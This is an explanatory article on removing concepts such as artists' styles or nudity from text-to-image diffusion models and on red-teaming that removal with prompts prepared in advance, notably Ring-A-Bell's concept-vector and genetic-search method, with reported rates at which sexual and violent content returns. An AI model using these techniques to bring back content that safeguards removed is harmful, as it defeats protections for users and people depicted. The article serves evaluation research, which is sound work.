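# Testing concept removal in text-to-image models with prompts prepared in advance

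## What it means to remove a concept from an image model, and to test the removal

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images from the internet, and the models learn to reproduce things the developers don't want, such as a living painter's style, sexual or violent imagery, or sometimes a particular kind of object. Retraining on a cleaned collection takes a lot of computing time and only partly works. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that one such attempt, version 2.0 of the openly available model Stable Diffusion, took 150,000 hours of GPU time. On a set of 4,703 test prompts, the retrained model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from version 1.4.

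Concept removal is the cheaper alternative. A developer changes a finished model, or the way it generates images, so that it stops depicting a target concept, which may be an object, a style or a kind of content. Many papers call this erasure or unlearning. Testers can ask for the concept by name and check the images, but a model that passes this test may still be able to draw the concept, so researchers also look for other prompts that might bring it back. One approach uses prepared prompts, which a tester makes in advance with only a text encoder, without running or inspecting the model to be tested.

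### From a prompt to a picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). Three networks in turn handle a prompt such as "a photo of a golf ball on a lawn".

The text encoder cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into a list of vectors, one for each token. The later stages receive only these vectors, not the prompt itself. Stable Diffusion typically uses the text encoder of CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match pictures with captions.

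The next component is the denoiser, a type of network called a U-Net. It works on a latent, a small grid of numbers that represents the image in compressed form. Generation starts from a latent full of random noise. At each step, the denoiser predicts the noise and the program subtracts a little of it, leaving a slightly cleaner latent for the next step. This usually takes around 50 steps. A decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass.

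The words enter the denoiser through its cross-attention layers. At each step, every region of the unfinished image yields a vector called a query, and every token yields two vectors, a key and a value. The more closely a region's query matches the key for "ball", the more the value for "ball" influences what appears there. Two weight matrices produce the keys and values from the text encoding, and one family of removal methods, discussed below, edits these matrices.

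A further device, classifier-free guidance, strengthens the effect of the prompt. The denoiser makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt's encoding *c* and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = ε(z) + α · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

Here z is the current latent, ε is the predicted noise, and α is a number above 1. Suppose the prediction for one entry in the grid is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it. At α = 7.5, the program uses 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. The bracketed term, 0.1 in this example, is roughly what "golf ball on a lawn" contributes at this step. A developer who wants to remove golf balls can reverse the sign of this term.

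### Three families of concept removal

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) sorts the methods into fine-tuning, closed-form editing of weights, and intervention during generation.

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, is the standard example of fine-tuning. It needs only the name of the target concept and no images. A frozen copy of the original model acts as teacher. At each training step the model under training produces a half-denoised image for the name, and the frozen copy predicts the noise in it twice, with and without the name. The training target is

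ε(z) − η · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

where η sets the strength. With the numbers above and η = 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1: the model learns to respond to "golf ball" by moving away from golf balls. A thousand such updates suffice.

The result depends on which weights the developer changes. The variant ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers. When applied to Van Gogh's style, it removes the style from images whose prompts contain his name and leaves other painters' styles mostly intact. ESD-u changes everything except the cross-attention layers, and it also removes traces of Van Gogh from other artists' styles.

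Closed-form editing dispenses with training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, call their method UCE. It changes only the matrices that produce keys and values. For each concept to remove, the developer names a substitute: for an artist's name, say, the word "art". UCE then looks for a new matrix W, close in its effects to the old matrix W₀, that minimises

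Σ ‖W·c − W₀·c*‖² + Σ ‖W·p − W₀·p‖²

The first sum runs over the concepts to remove, where c is the encoding of the concept's name and c* is the encoding of its substitute. The second runs over concepts p that the developer wants to keep. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution that takes less than a minute to compute. After the edit, the artist's name produces nearly the same keys and values that "art" produced before. Gandikota and colleagues could remove about 100 artists at once, but removing 500 made images in general worse.

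In the same paper, they compared UCE with ESD-u on ten classes of everyday objects. They generated 500 images per class and counted how many of them an image classifier recognised as the object. The table gives some of their results, in percent.

| Removed object | Original model | After ESD-u | After UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 97.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Parachute | 98.0 | 23.8 | 1.4 |
| Church | 73.8 | 54.2 | 8.4 |
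| Garbage truck | 85.4 | 10.4 | 14.8 |
| Cassette player | 15.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of all ten | 78.2 | 12.6 | 2.6 |
| Classes not removed | 78.2 | 63.2 | 79.8 |

Removal can be partial. ESD-u sometimes removed the crosses from churches but left the building, and it removed the ribs from parachutes. For cassette players, a classifier score near zero after removal means little, because the classifier seldom recognised them even in the original model's images.

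The remaining family of methods leaves the weights unchanged and steers each image as it forms. The simplest method is the negative prompt, which replaces the unprompted prediction in the guidance formula with a prediction for the unwanted concept, pushing the image away from that concept at every step. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) keeps the ordinary formula and subtracts an extra term that points towards the unwanted concept. This term acts only on entries of the latent where the prompt seems to be leading towards the concept, and usually only after a few warm-up steps, to preserve the image's composition. It changes the image as a whole less than a negative prompt does.

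"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" compares its method, ESD-x, with the two steering methods, Safe Latent Diffusion and negative prompts, on the styles of five modern artists. Thirteen participants rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that an image came from the artist in question. The average rating was 3.21 for images from the original model, 1.12 with ESD-x, 2.00 with Safe Latent Diffusion and 2.22 with negative prompts. The study was small and came from the paper that introduced the winning method, though the gap is wide.

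These methods date from 2022 and 2023, and researchers still measure new ones against them. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) includes both ESD-x and UCE among its comparison methods. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of ESD's objective for flow-matching models, a newer type that predicts velocity instead of noise. UCE is harder to apply to newer models. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), it fits any architecture with linear cross-attention projections, but recent models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX combine text and image through joint self-attention. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by fine-tuning only the text encoder, so that "a golf ball on a lawn" would encode much like "a lawn", and leaves the image-generating network unchanged.

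### Filters are something else

A filter checks the prompts that go into a model or the images that come out. A keyword list rejects prompts that contain certain words. Stable Diffusion's safety checker is a classifier that replaces the finished image with a black one if it detects unsafe content. Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, call such mechanisms detection-based and distinguish them from removal-based ones. A model behind a filter can still draw golf balls, because the filter only blocks the prompt or the image.

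Anyone who has an open model's code can leave the filter out, which the ESD paper gives as a reason for changing the weights. Steering during generation can be left out too, because it is also code around unchanged weights. Steering counts as removal because it changes the image that forms, but being easy to leave out makes it more like a filter than ESD and UCE are. Kim and Qi draw the line between filtering and removal differently, since they list GuardT2I, a system for detecting suspicious prompts, among their interventions during generation.

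If a commercial service refuses to return an image, a tester learns something about its filter, but not whether the model behind it can still draw the concept.

### Why the name can fail while the ability remains

Much of how a diffusion model draws a car does not depend on the word "car". Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar car images, one from a prompt with the word and one from a prompt without it. What cross-attention contributed depended on the word. Self-attention, by which regions of the image influence one another, contributed to the car's features in both cases. Editing the cross-attention layers can therefore break the link between the word and the image while leaving the model's ability to draw cars largely intact.

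In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) describe the goal developers usually set for removal, which is that the model should produce no image of the target concept for any prompt in a limited set. This goal doesn't cover prompts outside the set, so a model could meet it for "golf ball" and still produce a golf ball when given a description of a small dimpled white ball on a tee.

A normal-looking image of something else doesn't show whether the concept has been removed, either. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, note that a diffusion model also returns a coherent picture for a string of random letters. They distinguish two possible effects of removal. In avoidance, the prompt no longer guides the model to the concept, but the model can still depict it. In destruction, the model becomes unlikely to produce the concept however it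 is guided.

One study tested seven removal methods, including UCE and ESD-x, on ten objects and three art styles. With ordinary prompts, a classifier found the removed concept in 4.4% of images after UCE and 3.6% after ESD-x. Replacing the concept's name with an input vector learned with access to the modified model's weights raised these shares to 71.2% and 65.9%. In another experiment, the original model ran the first 5 of 50 denoising steps and the modified model ran the rest. After UCE, the concept appeared in 42.7% of the resulting images, compared with 78.0% when the original model ran all 50 steps. An image is still mostly noise after five steps, so the UCE model must have supplied a good part of the concept itself.

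A learned input could teach the model a concept it no longer had. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) tested this possibility in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, using small models of handwritten digits, one of which had never seen a certain digit. Learned inputs worked significantly worse for the missing digit. Pham and colleagues suspect that removal often amounts to a kind of input filtering that leaves the concept in the model. Retraining provides weaker evidence that the concept remains. Liu and Zhang found that concepts often came back after light fine-tuning of ESD and UCE models, but one of their two procedures shows the model example images of the concept, and a model without the concept could learn it from those images.

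Some methods come close to destroying the target concept, but they can also damage unrelated ones. In Lu and colleagues' tests, gradient ascent, which directly lowers the likelihood of the target concept, kept recognition of it at 0.6% with both ordinary and learned inputs. Recognition of unrelated concepts fell to 52.2%, compared with 75.0% for UCE. STEREO, which trains against adversarial prompts, is harder to classify. Recognition of the target was only 6.3% with learned inputs but 21.2% when the original model had done the first ten steps.

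### What "revocation" means here

In the literature on these tests, "revocation" can mean the return of a removed concept in a model's images. Hsu and colleagues use the word in this sense when they describe their aim as testing "whether a supposedly removed concept can be revoked". This is close to the Latin *revocare*, to call back, and almost the opposite of the ordinary English meaning, to cancel. If a developer has removed Van Gogh's style and some prompt produces swirling brushwork in his manner again, the style has been revoked, which is a failure for the developer.

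### What a tester has access to

Testers differ in how much of the model they can get at, and this largely decides how they can search for revocation.

Some testers have the full weights, because they built the model or its makers published them. They can run a white-box test, which uses the weights or gradients to work out how to change an input to make the model more likely to produce the concept. Pham and colleagues had this access, along with example images of the concept and moderate computing power. Hsu and colleagues derive another white-box test and note that it requires an unmodified model as well as the one under test, that the two must have similar architectures so that their noise predictions are comparable, and that a good estimate may take many samples. White-box tests give the most direct evidence of what a model can still produce. Their relevance to ordinary use is less clear,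 because the input they find may be a learned vector that doesn't correspond to any words a person could type.

Outsiders can only send prompts to a commercial service such as Midjourney and see the resulting images. This access is enough for a query-based test, in which the tester sends a prompt, examines the image, revises the prompt and tries again. Each round requires generating an image, and the final prompts are tailored to the model tested.

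A tester can also make the prompts using only a text encoder. CLIP's is public and is typically the one inside Stable Diffusion. Ring-A-Bell, the method of Hsu and colleagues, uses such an encoder to estimate what a concept adds to the encoding of a prompt, then searches for prompts whose encodings contain that addition. The tester runs the model under test only after the prompts are finished, and checks the images with a detector, which is a classifier for the concept. This means the tester cannot adapt the prompts to the model. Another risk is that the developer has altered the text encoder, as in *TEA*, so the tester's copy no longer matches the one in the model.

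### The earlier fixed test set

Before prepared prompts, there was a common set of prompts that anyone could run on any model. Schramowski and colleagues published this set, called I2P (inappropriate image prompts), together with Safe Latent Diffusion. They chose seven categories (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity) and described them with 26 keywords and phrases. For each keyword, they took the prompts behind the top 250 images on Lexica, a searchable collection of images that users had made with Stable Diffusion. Merging duplicates left 4,703 prompts.

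The prompts are real, and a program gathered them. Lexica's search compares the keyword with the images rather than the wording of the prompts, so most of the prompts look innocuous. A standard toxicity score flagged only 1.5% of them. Yet the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced images that the authors' classifiers judged inappropriate in 39% of cases, very few of which a list of forbidden words would have caught. Negative prompts reduced the rate to 18%, and the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion reduced it to 9%, which the authors say is about the classifiers' false alarm rate.

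Such a collection is limited as a test of removal because it covers only the categories its makers chose. I2P has no section for golf balls or Van Gogh's style, so someone who has removed either must choose new keywords and search a place where people have made many such pictures. Even for the concepts it covers, the collection may supply few useful prompts. When Hsu and colleagues looked for prompts for which more than half the images contained nudity, they found 95 among the 4,703. The prompts also record what users typed into the unmodified model, so they show how a modified model behaves under that kind of use, but nobody selected them to find the gaps that a removal leaves.

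People can look for those gaps by hand, as Javier Rando and colleagues did in 2022 with Stable Diffusion's safety filter. Hsu and colleagues call the manual selection of prompts that this required cumbersome and "not scalable". That complaint applies to any attempt to extend a fixed set by hand, one concept at a time, though not to I2P's automatic crawl. Hsu and colleagues used the 95 I2P prompts, and another 250 from I2P for violence, as starting prompts, the ordinary prompts from which they made their prepared ones.

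## How prompts are made with a text encoder alone

Hsu and colleagues presented Ring-A-Bell at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. To make a prompt with it, a tester computes a vector for the target concept and adds it to the encoding of a starting prompt. The tester then searches for a string of tokens whose encoding is close to the sum.

The method is based on Hsu and colleagues' suspicion that removal methods break the link between a concept and the words most closely tied to it, but leave the concept's associations with other text intact. After UCE, for example, a model may still generate the concept from a prompt whose encoding differs from those of the text the developer listed.

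### The concept vector

The tester begins by writing N pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair are worded as similarly as possible, but only one contains the target concept. A pair for cars could be "a car parked outside a bakery" and "a bicycle parked outside a bakery".

Hsu and colleagues told ChatGPT to write pairs of sentences that differed by only a few words. For Van Gogh's style, they asked it for words about landscapes and natural scenery, then paired each one with a copy that had "with Van Gogh style" added. Broader concepts have no single phrase to add or drop, so they had ChatGPT combine a list of words for the concept with a list of subjects and settings. They then replaced the words that expressed the concept.

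The text encoder, written f, turns every prompt into numbers. The concept vector c is the average difference within the pairs:

c = (1/N) · Σ [f(prompt i with the concept) − f(prompt i without it)]

(In the formulas for ESD and UCE, c stood for the encoding of a prompt or name. From here on it means the concept vector.)

Subtraction removes most of what the two prompts share, such as the bakery, but not everything, because the effect of the word "car" on an encoding depends on the words around it. Averaging over many pairs should largely cancel the effects specific to one sentence.

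Anything that differs in the same way in every pair stays in the vector. If a bicycle always replaces the car, c points towards cars and away from bicycles. A tester who wants only cars should therefore vary the substitutes. The choice of pairs helps define the concept being tested, and Hsu and colleagues found that their results varied with the number and subject matter of the pairs.

Changing as few words as possible also keeps the shared words in the same positions in both prompts. With the version of CLIP in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a full encoding holds 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 59,136 numbers. If f is this full list, subtraction compares the two prompts position by position. An extra word near the beginning moves all the later words along by one place, and many of the resulting differences have nothing to do with the concept.

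### From the vector to a prompt

Next, the tester encodes the starting prompt P and adds the concept vector, multiplied by a strength h:

goal = f(P) + h · c

At h = 0 the goal is the encoding of the starting prompt. A larger h moves the goal further towards the concept. The distance also depends on the length of c, so the same h can move the goal different distances for different concepts. Hsu and colleagues used h = 3.5 in their demonstration with cars and h = 0.9 in the one with Van Gogh's style.

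Nobody can type this goal into a model, because it is a set of numbers and in general no prompt has exactly that encoding. The last step is therefore a search for the sequence of K tokens whose encoding lies nearest to it:

minimise ‖f(P′) − goal‖² over all sequences P′ of K tokens

The double bars with the exponent stand for the squared distance between the two encodings, which is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. The sequence with the smallest distance becomes the prepared prompt. It replaces the starting prompt and need not share any words with it.

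Turning the result back into text lets the tester type it and can also make it work better in the image model. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, distinguish hard prompts, which consist of tokens, from soft prompts, which are learned input vectors. In one experiment, they used CLIP to learn a prompt from a target image, gave the prompt to Stable Diffusion and measured how similar the new image was to the target. On images from the web collection LAION, hard prompts of 8 tokens scored 0.697 and soft prompts of the same length scored 0.408, even though CLIP and the image model shared a text encoder. Soft prompts also can't be transferred between models whose input vectors differ in length or meaning, while hard prompts can be typed into any model that takes text.

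### A worked example with cars

Suppose an encoder turned every prompt into just two numbers. One pair of prompts encodes to (3, 1) with a car and (1, 1) without. Another encodes to (4, 3) with a car and (2, 2) without. The differences are (2, 0) and (2, 1), so

c = (2, 0.5)

In both pairs, the car adds 2 to the first number. The second number changes in only one pair, perhaps because of that pair's other words. With only two pairs, averaging halves this stray effect but doesn't remove it.

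Let the starting prompt be "a quiet street in the rain", with the encoding (1, 2). At a strength of 1.5, the goal is

(1, 2) + 1.5 · (2, 0.5) = (4, 2.75)

The tester can now compare candidates. One that encodes to (4, 2) has a squared distance of 0² + 0.75² = 0.56. Another, at (3, 3), has a squared distance of 1² + 0.25² = 1.06, so the candidate at (4, 2) is better. The starting prompt has a squared distance of 9.56.

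A different strength can reverse this order. At h = 0.5, the goal is (2, 2.25), and the candidate at (3, 3) is closer, with a squared distance of 1.56 compared with 4.06 for the one at (4, 2). A tester who changes the strength may therefore get a different prompt.

The example leaves out most of what makes the real task difficult. In two dimensions, a handful of candidates will usually include one near the goal. A real encoding has tens of thousands of numbers, and even the best sequence of tokens may be far from the goal. Squared distance also gives every number equal weight, whereas a denoiser may respond strongly to some and hardly at all to others. The method assumes that a car adds about the same thing to any scene, but a car in a street may well change an encoding differently from a toy car on a table. Finally, the candidate at (4, 2) is the better match for the goal, but the example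 has no denoiser, and finding out whether the candidate produces a car would require generating an image.

### Why the search is hard

Tokens are discrete, so a tester can replace "street" with "road" but can't move a tenth of the way from one to the other. Trying every prompt is impossible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁶, or about 1.5 × 10⁷⁵, different prompts of 16 tokens.

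The vocabulary also gives little guidance on which replacement to try. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Zheng and Fang (2026) study a related search, for words that describe something a set of images shows but their prompt doesn't mention. They point out that token numbers reflect how the tokenizer was built, not what the tokens mean, so neighbours in the list are usually unrelated. Their search problem also has many local optima, which are prompts that no small change improves even though much better ones exist. Because the encoder processes tokens in context, a token that brings one prompt closer to the goal may take another further away.

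One way round this is to adjust the vectors that represent the tokens. Each token enters the encoder as a vector from a lookup table, and the distance to the goal changes smoothly with these vectors. A program can therefore calculate the gradient, which gives the direction to move each vector, and follow it step by step. At the end, it has to replace each vector with the nearest one in the table to turn the result back into tokens.

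Rounding a continuous prompt to the nearest words at the end can ruin the result. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) found that, for a given task, a language model can have continuous prompts that perform within 2% of the best one yet round to arbitrary text, including the description of a contradictory task. The words nearest to a good vector may therefore be a poor guide to what the vector does.

The algorithm of Wen and colleagues, PEZ (also written PeZ), rounds throughout the search but keeps a set of unrounded vectors. At each step it rounds a copy of them to real tokens, calculates the gradient for the copy and applies it to the unrounded originals. For example, suppose two tokens lie at 0 and 1 on a line, the search starts at 0, and the gradients call for a move of 0.1 at each step. After six steps the unrounded value is 0.6, and the rounded copy switches to the token at 1. If the program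 rounded the value itself after every step, it would return to 0 each time. Wen and colleagues saw this kind of stagnation in older methods when the step size was badly chosen.

### What a genetic algorithm does

Hsu and colleagues used a different method, a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients. It works on a whole population of candidate prompts and improves them by selection and chance:

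1. The program draws a number of random token sequences and calculates each one's distance to the goal.
2. It picks parents, with a preference for candidates that lie closer to the goal.
3. It combines the parents. From the sequences A B C D and E F G H, for example, this crossover may produce A B G H.
4. It replaces a few tokens at random, which is called mutation, so that tokens missing from the population have a chance to enter.
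5. It scores the new candidates, keeps good ones and starts again.

In their experiments, Hsu and colleagues began with 200 random prompts and ran 3,000 generations. They chose the method because it performs competitively in very large discrete spaces. However, it may not find the nearest prompt, and two runs can produce different results.

Crossover and mutation are crude ways to edit text. Zheng and Fang note that a random replacement can change a candidate's meaning by any amount, so increasing mutation explores more but also does more damage to good candidates. They propose applying both operations to the tokens' vectors. Crossover then picks a point between two parents, mutation moves part of the way towards a random token, and the program rounds the result before scoring it. In their tests, this version did better than ordinary token swapping whenever mutation was used, and it continued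 to perform well when they raised the mutation rate.

In Zheng and Fang's comparison with gradient methods, the ranking depended on the computing budget. When every method could consider only 100 candidates or token replacements at a time, two gradient methods, AutoPrompt and GCG, found the prompts with the highest CLIP similarity to the images. When the genetic algorithms could use a population of 4,000 and the other methods also had larger budgets, Zheng and Fang's algorithm came first. But on ordinary photographs, with about 200 seconds of computing for each method, GCG reached a similarity of 0.465, their algorithm 0.445, token swapping 0.413 and PEZ 0.321.

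These figures concern the description of images, not the return of removed concepts, but they are a reason for caution about a test that finds no revocation, because the search may have produced poor prompts. A tester can partly check this by looking at how close the prompts came to the search's goal and by running them on the unmodified model, which should depict the concept.

### Why the result is often unreadable

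The objective does not reward grammar or sense. The search can use any token in the vocabulary, including word fragments, names, symbols and emoji, and it keeps the tokens that bring the encoding closer to the goal. Wen and colleagues describe PEZ's output as a mixture of gibberish and real words, with the real words still carrying a good deal of information. For example, the prompt for a picture of a campfire under the Milky Way contained words for both.

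A single odd token can convey a lot. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) tests several search methods for finding a prompt for a given picture. For a portrait of a goblin, GCG's prompt included a single token that names a web series about the game Dungeons & Dragons, which presumably stood for a whole world of such creatures. The same prompt also contained tokens with no visible connection to goblins.

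Search methods can produce readable prompts, though in that comparison only AutoDAN did, and only when it also took into account the probability a language model gave each next word. It was also one of the two best methods at maximising CLIP similarity, so readability didn't lower its score much. Ring-A-Bell's objective has no term for next-word probability.

The text of an unreadable prompt can suggest a misleading explanation of why it works. In *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023) added five characters to a prompt for a black bicycle against a brick wall, and the image moved away from bicycles towards something like a robot. The prompt ended in "wall" and the added characters began with an E, so they suspected an allusion to the film *WALL-E*. To test this, they tried adding the letter E, adding the film's name, and changing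 "wall" to "wall-E". The match between the image and the original prompt was 0.293 without any addition and stayed between 0.285 and 0.297 in these tests. It fell to 0.217 with the five characters from their search, so the allusion explains at most a small part of the effect.

A tester who finds a removed concept in an image may likewise be unable to tell which part of the prompt brought it back. The search doesn't exclude the concept's own name, so a prepared prompt for cars could contain "car" or a fragment of a related word. If that prompt produced cars, it would still show that removal was incomplete, but the result would be less surprising than if the prompt contained no such word.

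A search can also do well on its own measure without producing the right picture. In Zheng and Fang's experiments, a language model scored each token in a result 1 for a direct reference to the hidden concept, 0.5 for an indirect one and 0 for none. The best method averaged 0.088. Williams and colleagues found that every search method achieved higher CLIP similarity to the target picture than an ordinary image captioner did, yet the captioner's plain descriptions often led to images closer to the originals. They had used CLIP because GCG with its recommended settings would otherwise have required generating at least 512 images per step, but they concluded that CLIP similarity was a poor substitute for generating the images.

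This criticism applies only partly to Ring-A-Bell. Williams and colleagues compared a text with an image, while Ring-A-Bell compares one text encoding with another, and Stable Diffusion's denoiser receives the prompt as a text encoding. Wen and colleagues also compared text encodings when they searched for short prompts that matched long ones. In their examples, 3 or 4 tokens were enough to produce very similar pictures. But their target was the encoding of a real prompt, while Ring-A-Bell's is a calculated point that may not correspond to any prompt, and it is harder to predict how a denoiser would respond to such a point.

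### Other goals for the same kind of search

Zhuang and colleagues had already prepared prompts using only CLIP's text encoder in March 2023. Their method, QF-Attack ("query-free attack"), adds a five-character string to a prompt, chosen to make the new encoding as unlike the original as possible. Ring-A-Bell instead moves a prompt towards a specified concept.

QF-Attack measures likeness by cosine similarity, which depends on the direction of two vectors and not on their length. The points (4, 2.75) and (8, 5.5) have a cosine similarity of 1, the maximum, although the squared distance between them is 23.56. (Hsu and colleagues write that QF-Attack minimises cosine distance, which would make the two encodings more alike. The formula in Zhuang and colleagues' paper minimises similarity.)

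A targeted version of QF-Attack comes closer to the concept vector. It aims to delete one thing from a picture, such as a young man standing next to a snake. Zhuang and colleagues took ten sentences ending in "and a young man" and computed the difference between each sentence's encodings with and without that phrase, much as in Ring-A-Bell. They kept only the signs of the differences. Their threshold selected only the positions in the encoding that moved in the same direction in all ten pairs, and the search tried to change the prompt's encoding at those positions alone.

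For the two car pairs above, this rule would keep the first number, which rises in both pairs, and ignore the second, which rises in only one. Ring-A-Bell instead keeps a change of 0.5 in the second number. Its vector preserves how much each number changes, but it also includes some effects that may be specific to particular sentences.

Zhuang and colleagues also compared search methods on their own task, using 20 prompts and ten images per prompt. The average match between image and prompt was 0.277 with nothing added to the prompt and 0.271 with random characters added. Choosing characters greedily reduced it to 0.255, a gradient method to 0.226 and a genetic algorithm to 0.203. In the targeted version, the genetic algorithm and the gradient method had similar results, at 0.186 and 0.189.

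*MMA-Diffusion* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) attacks image models through both text and images. The text part searches for a prompt whose encoding resembles that of a target prompt, so it does not need a concept vector. With "a car parked outside a bakery" as the target, the search would aim for both the car and the bakery, while Ring-A-Bell would try to add a car to the scene in the starting prompt.

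*On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models* (2024) introduces a search for a suffix that makes a model draw an unrelated object, such as a dog or a bird, instead of what the prompt describes. The search's objective uses images as well as text. *CAHS-Attack* (2025) uses QF-Attack's original objective and, like QF-Attack, assumes access only to CLIP's text encoder, not to the diffusion model's weights or gradients.

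### What changes with length, strength and search method

Hsu and colleagues repeated their experiments with different choices at each stage and compared the success rates. The success rate is the share of prompts whose image contained the removed concept, according to a detector. They generated one image for each prompt prepared from the I2P starting prompts, 95 for sexual content and 250 for violence. The table gives the success rates, in percent, on ESD for prompts of different lengths.

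| Length in tokens | Sexual content | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.74 | not tested |
| 16 | 35.79 | 38.8 |
| 38 | 29.47 | 46.4 |
| 77 | 20.00 | 54.0 |

Longer prompts give the search more freedom, so they should come closer to the goal. They worked better for violence, but for sexual content the rate fell beyond 16 tokens. Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern with PEZ. Longer prompts always matched the target image better by CLIP's measure, but Stable Diffusion's pictures were best with prompts of about 16 tokens. They call this overfitting, because the extra tokens exploit the encoder but do nothing useful in the image model.

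Overfitting could explain the falling success rates for sexual content, but not the rising ones for violence. The genetic algorithm may also have made less progress with longer prompts in the same number of generations. Hsu and colleagues report success rates for these trials but not the distances the search reached, which would help separate the two explanations. Williams and colleagues, however, found that length made little difference to PEZ, GCG or random search once a prompt had at least 8 tokens.

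The effect of strength was less regular. For violence, success rates mostly rose with strength and then levelled off. Against negative prompts, the rate went from 66.0% at the lowest of four strengths to 80.0% at the highest, while on ESD it peaked at the second highest. For sexual content, Hsu and colleagues single out one middle value as the best, but on ESD the lowest value did slightly better. The rates there, from the lowest strength to the highest, were 31.58%, 24.21%, 29.47% and 28.42%. The largest gap is 30 of 95 images against 23, which could easily be chance.

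The choice of search method made a much larger difference in some cases. With sexual content as the target on ESD, the genetic algorithm had a success rate of 35.79% (34 images), while PeZ had 11.58% (11 images). The unaltered starting prompts had a success rate of 12.63%, so a tester who used only PeZ would have concluded that prepared prompts add nothing against ESD.

PEZ did better than the genetic algorithm against negative prompts, with 56.84% compared with 34.74%, and was ahead by a few points on two fine-tuning methods, Concept Ablation and Forget-Me-Not. For violence, the genetic algorithm did better on every model, with 54.0% compared with 32.0% on ESD. Hsu and colleagues gave both searches the same prompt length and strength. The violence prompts were 77 tokens long, well above the length at which Wen and colleagues got the best pictures from PEZ, so shorter prompts might have narrowed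 the gap.

The results for sexual content also show a weakness in checking prompts on the unmodified model. Prompts from both searches had a 93.68% success rate on that model, yet they gave very different impressions of how well ESD and negative prompts had removed the concept. A tester who runs both searches and counts a concept as recovered when either set of prompts brings it back depends less on the peculiarities of one algorithm, but has to prepare two sets of prompts.

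## Why the same prompts can be used on many models, and what that saves

Hsu and colleagues prepared their prompts with CLIP's text encoder and ran them on Stable Diffusion and on seven modified versions of it. They could do this because a prompt influences the image only through its encoding. With f for the text encoder, as before, and G for everything that comes after it,

image = G(f(P), noise)

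Most removal methods change the image generator G but not the text encoder f. ESD, UCE, Concept Ablation and Forget-Me-Not change the denoiser's weights, while negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion adjust its predictions. The encoder therefore turns a prepared prompt into the same list of vectors for all these models. In the example with two-number encodings, a candidate encoded as (4, 2) for one model has the same encoding for the others.

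The shared encoder gives each model the same input, but the models may respond to it differently. With Hsu and colleagues' 95 prompts for sexual content, success rates on the modified models ranged from 34.74% (negative prompts) to 91.58% (a medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion), compared with 93.68% on the unmodified model. On all seven modified models, the prepared prompts did better than the starting prompts. Concept Ablation's high rate of 89.47% is less informative than others because little had been removed from that model. The starting prompts alone had reached 58.95% on it, slightly more than on the unmodified model.

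The argument for reusing prompts holds only if the model has the same unmodified encoder that the tester used, and if the prepared encodings can still make the model generate the concept after the removal.

### Models whose encoder the developer has changed

TEA, the method of Farashah and colleagues, changes f and leaves G unchanged. For sexual content, it was trained on 50 prompts containing the concept, each paired with five anchor prompts that describe the same scene without it. A small network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the two kinds of prompt by their encodings, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. A second training term keeps the anchors' encodings close to their original values, to protect other content.

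The tester searched for prompts using encoder f, but the model now uses a different encoder, f′. If f placed a prompt at (4, 2), near the goal for cars, f′ might place it at (1.5, 2).

Obtaining f′ and starting again may not help much, because the concept vector shrinks. Suppose f′ encodes both "a car parked outside a bakery" and "a bicycle parked outside a bakery" as (1, 1), so their difference is (0, 0). If the same holds for every pair, c is zero and the goal is f′(P) at any strength, so the search would look for a paraphrase of the starting prompt. A tester could instead keep the old goal, at which the unchanged denoiser may still draw a car, and search for text that f′ maps to it, but such text may not exist.

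In practice, alignment is less complete than this. Farashah and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate concept prompts from anchors at each layer of the encoder, and converted its error rate ε into a distance, 2(1 − 2ε), which is 2 for perfect separation and 0 for guessing. In the original encoder, concept prompts and anchors were separable at every layer. TEA reduced the distance between them throughout the transformer layers, most strongly in the last ones. The distance between concept prompts and unrelated captions stayed near 2, so the encoder could still distinguish texts with different meanings.

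They then tested different methods for removing sexual content from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using sets of attack prompts that other researchers had published, including one made with Ring-A-Bell. The table gives the success rates of the Ring-A-Bell prompts, in percent.

| What the method changes | Method | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Unmodified model | 98.13 |
| Denoiser | SPM | 91.59 |
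| Denoiser | ESD | 26.17 |
| Denoiser | UCE | 21.50 |
| Denoiser | SalUn | 3.74 |
| Denoiser | GLoCE | 0.00 |
| Guidance during generation | Safe Latent Diffusion (strong) | 97.20 |
| Prompt encoding and denoising, during generation | SAFREE | 76.64 |
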